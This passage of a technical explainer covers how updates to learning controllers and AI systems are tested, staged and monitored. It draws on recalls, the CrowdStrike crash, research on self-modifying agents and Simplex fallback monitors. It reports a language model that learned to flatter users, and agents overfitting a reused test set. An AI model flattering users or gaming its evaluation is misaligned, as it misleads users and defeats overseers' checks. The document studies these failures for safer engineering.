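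The evidence includes simulations of what would have happened in recorded situations if the software had acted differently. It also includes driving data from earlier releases that engineers still consider relevant. Without the older data, the count of miles driven without incident would restart from zero with every update. Using it means assuming that the update has not changed the behaviour in question.

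When the board approves a change, it also decides how to release it. The board can exclude conditions such as dense fog, spread the release over time, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the miles among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault that the tests missed. If a fault causes one crash per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the chance of a crash to about 10%.

A small first stage can also miss the fault. The table shows the chance that a fault appears at least once during the first day if every unit runs for 24 hours.

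| Units in the first stage | Fault appears once per hour | Once per 1,000 hours | Once per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost certain | 21% | 0.2% |
| 100 | Almost certain | 91% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 21% |

### The school buses

A 2025 Waymo software update had a fault that was discovered only after broad release. Waymo described it in a recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were obstructing a bus or another priority vehicle. The update, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as obstructing it. The car then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out or its red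 lights flashing.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, again in stages. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so a clean record from earlier releases was no evidence that it would stay harmless. An update to one part of the software can change what an untouched part does, which is the weakness in counting miles from earlier releases towards a new one.

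The update did not end the incidents. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five incidents in November, after an earlier software fix. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is looking into others from January 2026, after the recall. In one later case, the car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote operator, who wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. Tests of the driving software alone would not have revealed that failure, because the operator was part of the closed loop.

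### When the old version has the same fault

Reverting helps only if the older controller lacks the fault. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The resulting recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers software dating back to March 2022, so reverting to the previous release would not have helped. On the day of the incident, Waymo instead stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where the risk of flooding on faster roads was high. It had no final software fix when it filed the recall in May.

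NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time by driving between cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

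Such restrictions take effect faster than a new controller and need less testing, because they keep the car out of certain situations instead of changing what it does in them. But engineers have to know which situations to avoid. The measures that followed the Phoenix events did not prevent those near San Francisco. In the school bus case, the Austin district wanted a restriction that would stop Waymo from operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

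### Two failed releases outside physical control

The next two cases involve no physical plant, but their acceptance tests went wrong in ways that could also happen with a controller.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a file of new detection rules that crashed their computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that was defined with 21 input values, when the program on the customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type, including those used in testing, accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific 21st value, so the program tried to read beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

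CrowdStrike had a validator that checked each file before release, but it also assumed 21 values. The validator compared the new rules with the definition and did not run them in the real program. Running them there would have been equivalent to a hardware-in-the-loop test. CrowdStrike has since added tests for every new set of rules.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for the company's confidence: a stress test in March, trust in the validator, and earlier successful releases of the same type. There had been four such releases, but they were not a fair sample because none of them used the 21st value. Even a fair sample of four successful releases would only have put an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate.

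CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters. It did not stage the release of rule files, which it treated as configuration data and designed for quick release. A first stage of even ten computers would probably have revealed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the program the relevant kind of notification.

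The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Withdrawing the file could not undo the crashes, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected software to be back online. Similarly, restoring the old controller cannot save a car that is already in a losing state.

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was different because the company did try the update on a small group first. The update changed GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard test results had generally looked good and users in the small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It completed the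 release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The trial measured, among other things, how often users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had also added those ratings to the model's training. A model that learns to flatter people can score well in both the training and the trial, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem. An engineer would make the same mistake by training a cruise control to brake late because passengers find it smoother, then accepting it because passengers in a trial found it smooth.

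## What happens when updates follow one another

Even a trial that measures the right thing will sometimes pass a bad candidate by luck, and a controller that keeps learning produces one candidate after another. Suppose each acceptance test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, and a learning algorithm proposes 20 harmful updates. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

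$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If the tests are not independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. A wrong acceptance can have lasting effects, because the learner continues from the damaged controller and the next candidate only has to match it.

### An error budget

The usual remedy is to fix the total risk in advance and divide it among the tests. If engineers know that there will be 20 updates, they can run each test at 0.25%. A controller that learns indefinitely needs shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One common choice gives update $k$ the share

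$$\alpha_k = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the shares of any number of updates add up to less than 5%. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any error stays below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. This requires each test's chance of error to stay within its share, whatever happened in the earlier tests.

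Smaller shares of the allowed error probability require more clean runs. To show that a candidate fails in at most 1% of runs, with a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong, engineers need about $\ln(1/\alpha)/0.01$ clean runs. When $\alpha$ is 5%, this is the $3/n$ rule.

| Test | Permitted error | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single test | 5% | 299 |
| 1st update | 3.0% | 348 |
| 20th update | 0.0076% | 944 |
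| 100th update | 0.0003% | 1,265 |

The 20th update needs about 3.2 times as many clean runs as a single test at 5%. After that the requirement grows slowly, and the 100th update needs a third more runs than the 20th. But good candidates fail the test more often as the requirement grows. One with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the single test 74% of the time and the 20th test only 39% of the time. If engineers can do at most 944 runs per test, no update after the 20th can pass, however good it is.

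The count $k$ has to include every test, even those that ended in rejection. Otherwise, if a learner submitted 20 candidates and 19 were rejected, only one test would be counted.

### When the test stops the learning

A statistically valid test can require too many runs to be practical. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, study robots that learn new tasks and must not get more than 5 percentage points worse at old ones. They compare the old and new controllers by running both from the same starting situations. With the error budget above and three comparisons, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,229 pairs of runs per comparison for the first update. It needs that many even if the two controllers' outcomes never differ on the old tasks, because it uses only the fact that each difference lies between −1 and 1. A test that counts how often the outcomes differ needs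 117 pairs in the same case.

The choice of test greatly affected how many updates passed in a simple simulation of a robot learning to push objects. With 2,000 runs available per update, the test that counts disagreements accepted 81 of 256 updates, and the Hoeffding test accepted none. Neither accepted an update that broke the requirements.

However, neither did as well as a learner that retrained on old and new demonstrations together and adopted every result without a test. Ma and Wu gave each method its own learner and measured success over all ten tasks at the end. The learner that retrained on all the demonstrations reached 100%, and the one with the better test reached 60%. Adopting every result without the old demonstrations gave 28%, slightly worse than never updating. How the learner was trained therefore mattered more here than how it was tested. The simulated tasks were very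 easy, though, with one action each, so the 100% is probably weak evidence about real robots.

### Slightly worse than the last version

An error budget limits wrong acceptances, but quality can also decline when every test gives the right answer. Suppose a test accepts a new cruise control if it starts braking at most 1 m later than the previous version. When closing at 20 m/s, the original starts braking at a distance of 45 m, which leaves 5 m to spare. Five updates can use up that 5 m, and a sixth can cause a crash, even though each version was within 1 m of its predecessor. A linear loop can lose its stability margin over several small updates in the same way.

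Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it for diagnostic algorithms in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), after the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a plan approved in advance. They judged each algorithm on its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They counted an update as acceptable if it improved at least one of these and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

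The simulations covered several approval policies. "Reset" compares each candidate with the last approved version, and "Baseline" compares it with the first. "BAC" (bad approval count) requires the candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and also has an error budget.

In one simulation, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. The measure that lost points alternated from one candidate to the next, so both measures slowly fell. In another simulation, candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version.

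| Policy | Reference version | Slow decline | Improvement, then swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset | Last approved | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | First | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | All approved | 77.8% | 79.9% |

A moving reference allowed the slow decline, because each version was acceptable compared with the one before. A fixed reference prevented that but did not protect later gains. Once the algorithm had improved from 70% to 80%, a candidate at 75% still compared well with the first version. Comparing each candidate with every approved version avoided both problems.

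This protection slows progress. In simulations where every candidate was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% when every update was adopted. BAC's error budget also covers only a moving window, which was 15 rounds long in these simulations. When a test drops out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. With an unlimited window, the budget would shrink until hardly any update could pass, which statisticians call "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

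BAC failed in a simulation where the ranking of the versions changed over time. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that this kind of protection holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Data from a controller on a machine that wears out don't meet that condition.

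Ma and Wu propose testing each new version against a reference version, which is replaced only when the test data show that the new version is at least as good. In their example, a robot's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then drops to 26%. A test against the original version would accept the final version because 26% is within 5 points of 30%. With their method, the robot would have to stay within 5 points of 90% if the test had confirmed the rise, but gains too small to confirm would not be protected.

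An easier solution for the cruise control is to require every version to stop with at least 3 m to spare, so that it does not matter which version came before.

### Learning the test instead of the task

All these calculations assume fresh data for each test, which is slow to collect if every run takes an hour on a real robot. Reusing one set of test cases saves time, but if the learner keeps changes that score well on those cases by chance, and then tries more changes like them, the controller gradually adapts to chance features of the test set.

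Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated this with 100 test cases and 50 proposed changes to a prediction model. The original model was already the best possible. The simulated developer adjusted the weights of irrelevant inputs and, whenever a change passed, pushed the same weight further. Testing each change at the 10% level approved at least one inferior model in 75% of simulations. By the end, the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

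The 75% does not prove that reuse was the cause, because 50 tests at the 10% level could go wrong that often with fresh data too. The gap between the apparent and the real AUC is stronger evidence.

One protection is to tell the developer only whether a change passed. This limits how much anyone can learn about the test cases, and it lets us count the changes the developer might submit. The first answer can lead to two different next candidates, the first two answers to four, and so on, which gives $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ possible candidates over 15 tests. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them covers every path the developer could take, but it leaves each test only 0.0003%.

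Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost power by recycling the allowed error probability, so that when a change passes, its share goes to later tests. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the chance of making at least one error. Passing a good change is not an error, and once a bad change has passed, further errors do not affect whether at least one has occurred. Their methods also account for the tendency of successive versions of a model to resemble each other. In a simulation with 800 test cases and a developer who kept retraining on new data, the equal division approved 2 of 15 possible updates on average and the recycling methods approved 4.5 to 5.5. The best of them ended with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75.

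Other methods round the reported scores or add random noise to them. According to Feng and colleagues, these methods need impractically large test sets in many applications for the guarantee to hold.

### The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

Errors would not accumulate if every update came with a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system in *Goedel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change is more useful than carrying on unchanged, which includes continuing to search for something better.

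The proof covers the machine's whole future, including the later changes that the new program would make, so a sequence of updates needs no separate argument. The machine can rewrite its own goal (its utility function), but only after proving that the rewrite is useful under its current goal. This requirement rules out switching to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

The machine makes a change only if it can prove that the change is an improvement, which may rule out nearly all improvements to a learning system. For example, proving that a retrained network will drive better requires a formal model of roads, weather and other drivers.

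### Changing on measured results

Recent self-modifying systems no longer require the proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent (a language model with tools) that edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, so the search can branch from any of them, not only the latest. The agent cannot change the procedure that manages the archive and selects which versions to branch from. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) follows this line of work through to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well each version's descendants perform as a group.

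Many such systems keep a change if its score went up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tried this rule on small language models that edited their own instructions, with each edit scored on the same 40 problems. No large improvement was available, yet the models adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. On fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these changes did not help, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

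PACE replaces the rule with a betting game. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and a version wins when it solves a problem that the other fails. Other problems don't count. An imaginary stake starts at 1, grows by half when the new version wins and shrinks by half when the old one wins. If the new version is no better, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The system can check the stake after every problem and adopt the change as soon as it reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. With this test, the models adopted fewer than one change per run on average. But the 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so the risk of adopting a change that is no better still accumulates over a long run.

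*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) combines this kind of test with an error budget for the whole sequence. Before any results come in, the system fixes the candidate and the test procedure, then reserves the share $\alpha_k$. In the betting version, it adopts the candidate only if the stake reaches $1/\alpha_k$. This keeps the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement below the chosen limit, such as 5%. With the budget above, the 20th test would need a stake of about 13,000, which takes at least 24 wins.

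Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the system must not be able to alter its evaluator, its access to test data or its record of the budget. Zhou and colleagues draw a similar boundary for robots that improve their own learning procedures. If the part that checks updates can change, an evaluator has to judge those changes, and the robot must not be able to read, train on or modify that evaluator.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that chooses how finely to divide an interval when computing integrals. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds. A rule that adopted any candidate with a better score on eight sampled problems made at least one bad change in 76.5% of the sequences. The statistical Gödel machine made none. Its final settings were also slightly better, solving 77.7% of the problems compared with 75.8% for the simpler rule, but it used nearly nine times as many comparisons.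 A plain 5% test, with no budget for the sequence, did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons.

In a second set of simulations, the budget cut the share of sequences with a wrong acceptance from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also blocked some useful updates, so the final results were worse. Forty tests, each with a 5% chance of a wrong acceptance, could in theory produce at least one in 87% of sequences. The plain test's rate was much lower, at least partly because 5% is an upper limit and a clearly harmful candidate passes far less often. The budget protects against a sequence of borderline candidates, and these experiments contained few that did any damage.

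The third experiment trained an image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws where the old version was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old version was right, so the system adopted it. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate, trained from the adopted version, had scored 0.4 points higher in development. In the test, it was right on 401 draws where the adopted version was wrong, and wrong on 405 where the adopted version was right, so the system rejected it. These two decisions show little beyond the fact that the procedure runs.

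Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength, only a finite number of updates will ever be accepted. In one of their examples, improvements are already hard to detect by the tenth test. A test limited to 512 comparisons detects a modest improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 5% of the time with the tenth test's share of the budget. No other test under the same limits could exceed 15%.

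### Successors in 2026

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this acceptance rule and points out a gap in it. Each update can change the data on which the next one is tested. For example, a traffic-light controller that shortens queues may attract more traffic. The old guarantee may still hold then, but nobody has proved it. In single runs on 52 software problems, Sengupta's system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These gains are not evidence for the acceptance rule, because Sengupta left it out of the runs to save time.

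Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use two conditions. A candidate has to improve enough on tasks that the current version fails, and its results on the other tasks may change only by a limited amount. If the current version fails a share $Z$ of tasks, the failed tasks contribute $L$ to the average score, and scores on the rest change by at most $d$ on average, then

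$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)\,d.$$

With $Z = 20\%$ and $d = 0.05$, $L$ must exceed 0.04, so scores on the failed tasks have to rise by more than 0.2 on average. As the system improves, fewer failures remain to repair. Below a failure rate of about 4.8%, even repairing all of them could not outweigh the permitted change, so no further update can pass the rule. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses on the other tasks, instead of assuming the worst, allows progress beyond that point.

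*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that reduces the amount of testing. It compares a batch of candidates with the current version on tasks in random order, and stops when it can identify an acceptable candidate or conclude that there is none. If the testing budget runs out first, the current version stays. In later rounds, BranchCert also uses earlier scores to predict the results, which reduces testing further. Wrong predictions make testing take longer but do not weaken the guarantee.

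One test of BranchCert used a language model that rewrote its own instructions in six chains of eight rounds, with the same $1/k^2$ error budget. To qualify, a candidate had to gain at least 2 points on mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 on general-knowledge questions. BranchCert needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decision in 384 replays. In 41 of the 48 rounds, no candidate qualified. A rule that tested candidates on three problems of each kind accepted an unqualified one in 58% of the replays. Using 30 problems raised this to 77%, probably because ties became rarer and a lead of one problem was enough to win.

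When each rule ran its own learner, the three-problem rule accepted 22 changes over three runs, 18 of them unqualified, and mathematics accuracy ended 0.8 points below where it started. BranchCert accepted three changes and gained 11.2 points.

BranchCert compares each candidate only with the current version, so it does not prevent bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over successive updates. Ten accepted updates could together lower the general-knowledge score by 20 points even if every decision were correct. BranchCert accepted at most two updates in each of the six chains, and the chains' scores on fresh general-knowledge questions rose by 0.4 points on average.

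## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

Even careful testing of a series of candidates may let a bad one through, and some candidates are too large to verify. Engineers can limit the damage by checking a candidate's actions while it runs. A runtime monitor tests each proposed action against a safety condition, and if the action fails, a fallback controller takes over. The fallback is simpler than the candidate and has a safety proof. The candidate needs no proof of its own, because the monitor blocks any action that would take the plant to a state the fallback cannot handle.

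### Upgrading control software while it runs

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, the best-known arrangement of this kind, in the 1990s to make upgrades less risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager did not want it because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the whole process.

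Running the software on several computers does not solve this problem. Suppose three computers vote on each command. If engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, those two outvote the third and the system carries out their faulty commands. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex tests how the plant behaves instead of counting votes, so the old and new controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within its safety limits. A new controller first runs in shadow mode and takes over once its output has settled. If it then pushes the plant towards the limits, a trusted controller takes control back. The trusted controller can be much less capable than the new one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this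 asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. In a car, a fallback that can only stop the car may be enough.

The team demonstrated the design by balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve control but not degrade it. The demonstrations could not prove this, but the safety argument for Simplex does not depend on which bugs people try.

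### One control cycle

The argument rests on the recoverable region $R$, a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the plant never leaves while the fallback is in control. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, write the control cycle as an algorithm, which amounts to four steps:

1. The monitor reads the plant's state.
2. The candidate and the fallback each compute an action.
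3. The monitor predicts every state the plant could be in one control period later if it receives the candidate's action.
4. If all of those states are in $R$, the plant receives the candidate's action. Otherwise it receives the fallback's.

If the plant starts the cycle in $R$, it also ends the cycle in $R$. When the candidate's action is applied, the monitor has just checked this, and when the fallback acts instead, it follows from the definition of $R$. By induction, the plant never enters an unsafe state, whatever the candidate proposes.

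One example is the car that closes on another at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes ten decisions per second. The fallback is full braking, so $R$ contains the states in which the gap is at least the braking distance, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The candidate is the rule that brakes at 35 m. If it proposes to hold speed, the gap will be 2 m smaller at the next decision, so the monitor allows this only when the gap is at least 42 m. Below that, the fallback brakes, and the car stops with up to 2 m to spare.

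At 18 m/s the same calculation gives a boundary of 34.2 m. The candidate brakes before that point, so the monitor does not intervene. The update therefore still takes effect at the speeds where it is safe.

The monitor can accept a shorter distance than the 54.35 m rule, which has to allow for any action. With the same half second between decisions, 50 m is enough if the candidate's proposed action is to hold speed, and about 46 m is enough if it is to brake at 2 m/s².

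### Computing the recoverable region

Few plants are as simple as a braking car. For a plant that has to stay near a target, engineers often use a Lyapunov function to find an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback always returns. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, did this for a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole at its end upright. If $x$ is the vector of two angles and two angular speeds, measured from the target, the region is

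$$x^T P x < 1,$$

where an optimiser chooses the matrix $P$ to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The left-hand side is 0 at the target and 1 at the boundary, so it works as an index of how close the pendulum is to the point of no return. On their hardware it took less than half a microsecond to compute. They also sampled the boundary in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. As they point out, such sampling is not a guarantee.

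Maderbacher and colleagues instead compute reachable sets under the fallback until no new states appear. One of their examples has a quantity that either rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each cycle and has to stay between −3 and 8. From starting values between 0 and 1, the fallback keeps it between −1 and 2, so that is the first recoverable region. It is much smaller than necessary, so their tool extends it during operation:

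- The candidate tries to move to 4. The tool calculates that the fallback would bring the value back down from there, and adds the states up to 4 to the region.
- The candidate tries to move to 6. From there the fallback would let the value keep rising past 8, so the extension fails. The tool then searches for a patch and finds that two "down" commands lead from 6 back to 4. It adds these commands to the fallback and extends the region to 6.

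The patch applies only to states outside the old region, so everything already proved about the fallback remains true.

For a simulated racing car, computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, extending it took less than a second, and a plain check took about 10 milliseconds. A fast-moving car may not be able to wait for an extension, so the fallback can act immediately and the computer can finish the proof later for use on the next lap.

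In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) move the slow calculations to the design stage. They divide the operating conditions into small ranges and compute a safe region for each. The monitor then assembles the relevant regions as the robot moves. The monitor can also choose among several fallback controllers. On a path-following robot, its decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

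The fallback controller does not have to be verified. In the design in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), both controllers are black boxes and the monitor checks more at runtime. Jäger and colleagues explain that such designs verify whole sequences of commands and use a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time. In one case study, a system that used neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe actions.

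### Replacing an action or adjusting it

Simplex hands control to a different controller. Other designs leave the candidate in charge and change only the action that fails the test.

| Method | What engineers need beforehand | What happens to an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A fallback and its recoverable region | The fallback's action replaces it |
| Shield | A model with finitely many states and actions | A permitted action replaces it |
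| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a function that marks a safe set | The filter moves it to the nearest permitted action |
| Predictive safety filter | A model and a safe set in which plans can end | The filter moves it to the nearest action with a safe continuation |
| Fixed limit | A proof that covers every action within the limit | The limit clips it |

To build a shield, a tool first marks the unsafe states. It then marks as losing any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Because the tool goes through the states one by one, it must first approximate a car's continuous gap and speed with a finite set of values.

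A control barrier function is a barrier certificate for a plant whose action is still open. For the car, we can use the margin $m$, the gap minus the braking distance. The filter requires that

$$\dot m \ge -\kappa m,$$

so the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Earlier we found that $\dot m = -v(1 + u/b)$ for an acceleration $u$, and substituting this gives

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\kappa m}{v} - 1\right).$$

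With $\kappa = 1$ per second and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the filter lets the car hold its speed at a distance of 60 m. It requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, 3.75 m/s² at 45 m, and the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. If the candidate already brakes hard enough, the filter does not change its action. The Simplex monitor would not override the candidate until the distance fell to 42 m and would then brake fully, so the barrier filter intervenes earlier but more gently.

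A badly chosen barrier can require more than the system can physically do. Suppose engineers require the closing speed in metres per second never to exceed half the gap in metres. With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car is exactly at the limit. The gap is shrinking by 20 m every second, so the speed would have to fall by 10 m/s every second, but the brakes can reduce it by only 5 m/s every second. The filter then has no permitted action, even though full braking would still just avoid a collision. Jäger and colleagues raise this problem, and add that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators.

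Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger proposed predictive safety filters in 2018. At each decision, the filter searches for a plan of, say, 20 actions that stays within the limits and ends in a set where a known controller is safe. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the candidate's action. The filter sends only that first action to the plant, then plans again. If the next search fails or takes too long, the filter can follow the rest of the previous plan, which is still safe if the model is accurate.

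A fixed limit is the simplest option because it requires no prediction during operation. For example, engineers might let the candidate change the current controller's command by at most 0.5 m/s². If the current controller starts full braking at 20 m/s with a 45 m gap ahead, the car still brakes at 4.5 m/s² or harder and stops within 44.4 m. With a limit of 1 m/s², it could need 50 m and crash. The limit must be strict enough for the most dangerous state, so it is stricter than necessary in the others.

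Blending the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the fallback as danger approaches, can produce an unsafe command even when each controller's own command is safe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it. Jäger and colleagues note that such cancellation makes blended controllers hard to certify.

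### Giving control back to a learned controller

In early versions of Simplex, a rejected controller stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) retrain a rejected neural network while the fallback is in control, then return control to the network automatically. During retraining, the network runs in shadow mode, and a simulation predicts where each of the network's proposed actions would lead. Any action that would take the system out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty.

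The condition for returning control to the network has to be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers would alternate constantly. When one simulated rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the nearest obstacle would otherwise be less than 0.41 m away at the next step. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps.

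The fallback intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks without the monitor from 1,000 starting positions. The original network proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these runs and the retrained one in 8. Runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less, presumably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover encountered. But the obstacles never moved, so the improvement may be smaller in a changing environment.

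They also retrained a controller for a simulated insulin pump, where the fallback turns the pump off because an excessive dose can't be reversed. The original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and after 61 updates it did so in none. They had deliberately undertrained the original network, which left a lot of room for improvement.

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies a similar idea to learning on a real plant. A verified "teacher" takes over when the learner's actions become unsafe, and also corrects what the learner has learned.

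Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on physical machines, though without retraining. When someone pushed a Furuta pendulum hard, the neural network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to a linear fallback controller, which brought the index $x^T P x$ below 0.1 before the network took over again.

The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor, with a laser scanner to measure distances. The monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and 1 m/s in a nearer one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's 0.1-second cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, the monitor limited its speed on the bends, and the rover reached the end of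 the corridor without an emergency stop. These demonstrations had only a few runs each, so they show that the mechanism works on real hardware but not how often it would fail.

### Unseen obstacles and late decisions

A monitor can react only to what its sensors measure. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a monitor for self-driving cars that looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height $h$ at distance $d$ only if

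$$h \ge kd + c,$$

where $k$ and $c$ depend on the scanner and the settings. With $k = 0.02$ and $c = 0.2$ m, for illustration, it will detect an obstacle 1 m high from 40 m away, but may miss one half a metre high until it is 15 m away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² and reacts instantly can then drive safely at 20 m/s if all obstacles are at least 1 m high, but at only 12 m/s if some are half as high. Driving more slowly therefore makes up for poor detection, except for obstacles lower than 0.2 m, which the algorithm may never detect.

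The monitor and the candidate can also fail together. Nesti and colleagues run them in separate parts of the same computer, so that a crash or an attack in one part does not reach the other. But the rover's network and its monitor use distances from the same laser scanner, so a fault in the scanner could mislead both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that drawing components as separate boxes in a diagram does not show that they are independent. Engineers have to analyse shared sensors, power, processors and communication.

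A monitor that tests only the current state can act too late even with perfect measurements, as the 45 m braking rule did with half a second between decisions. The third step of the cycle therefore checks one period ahead.

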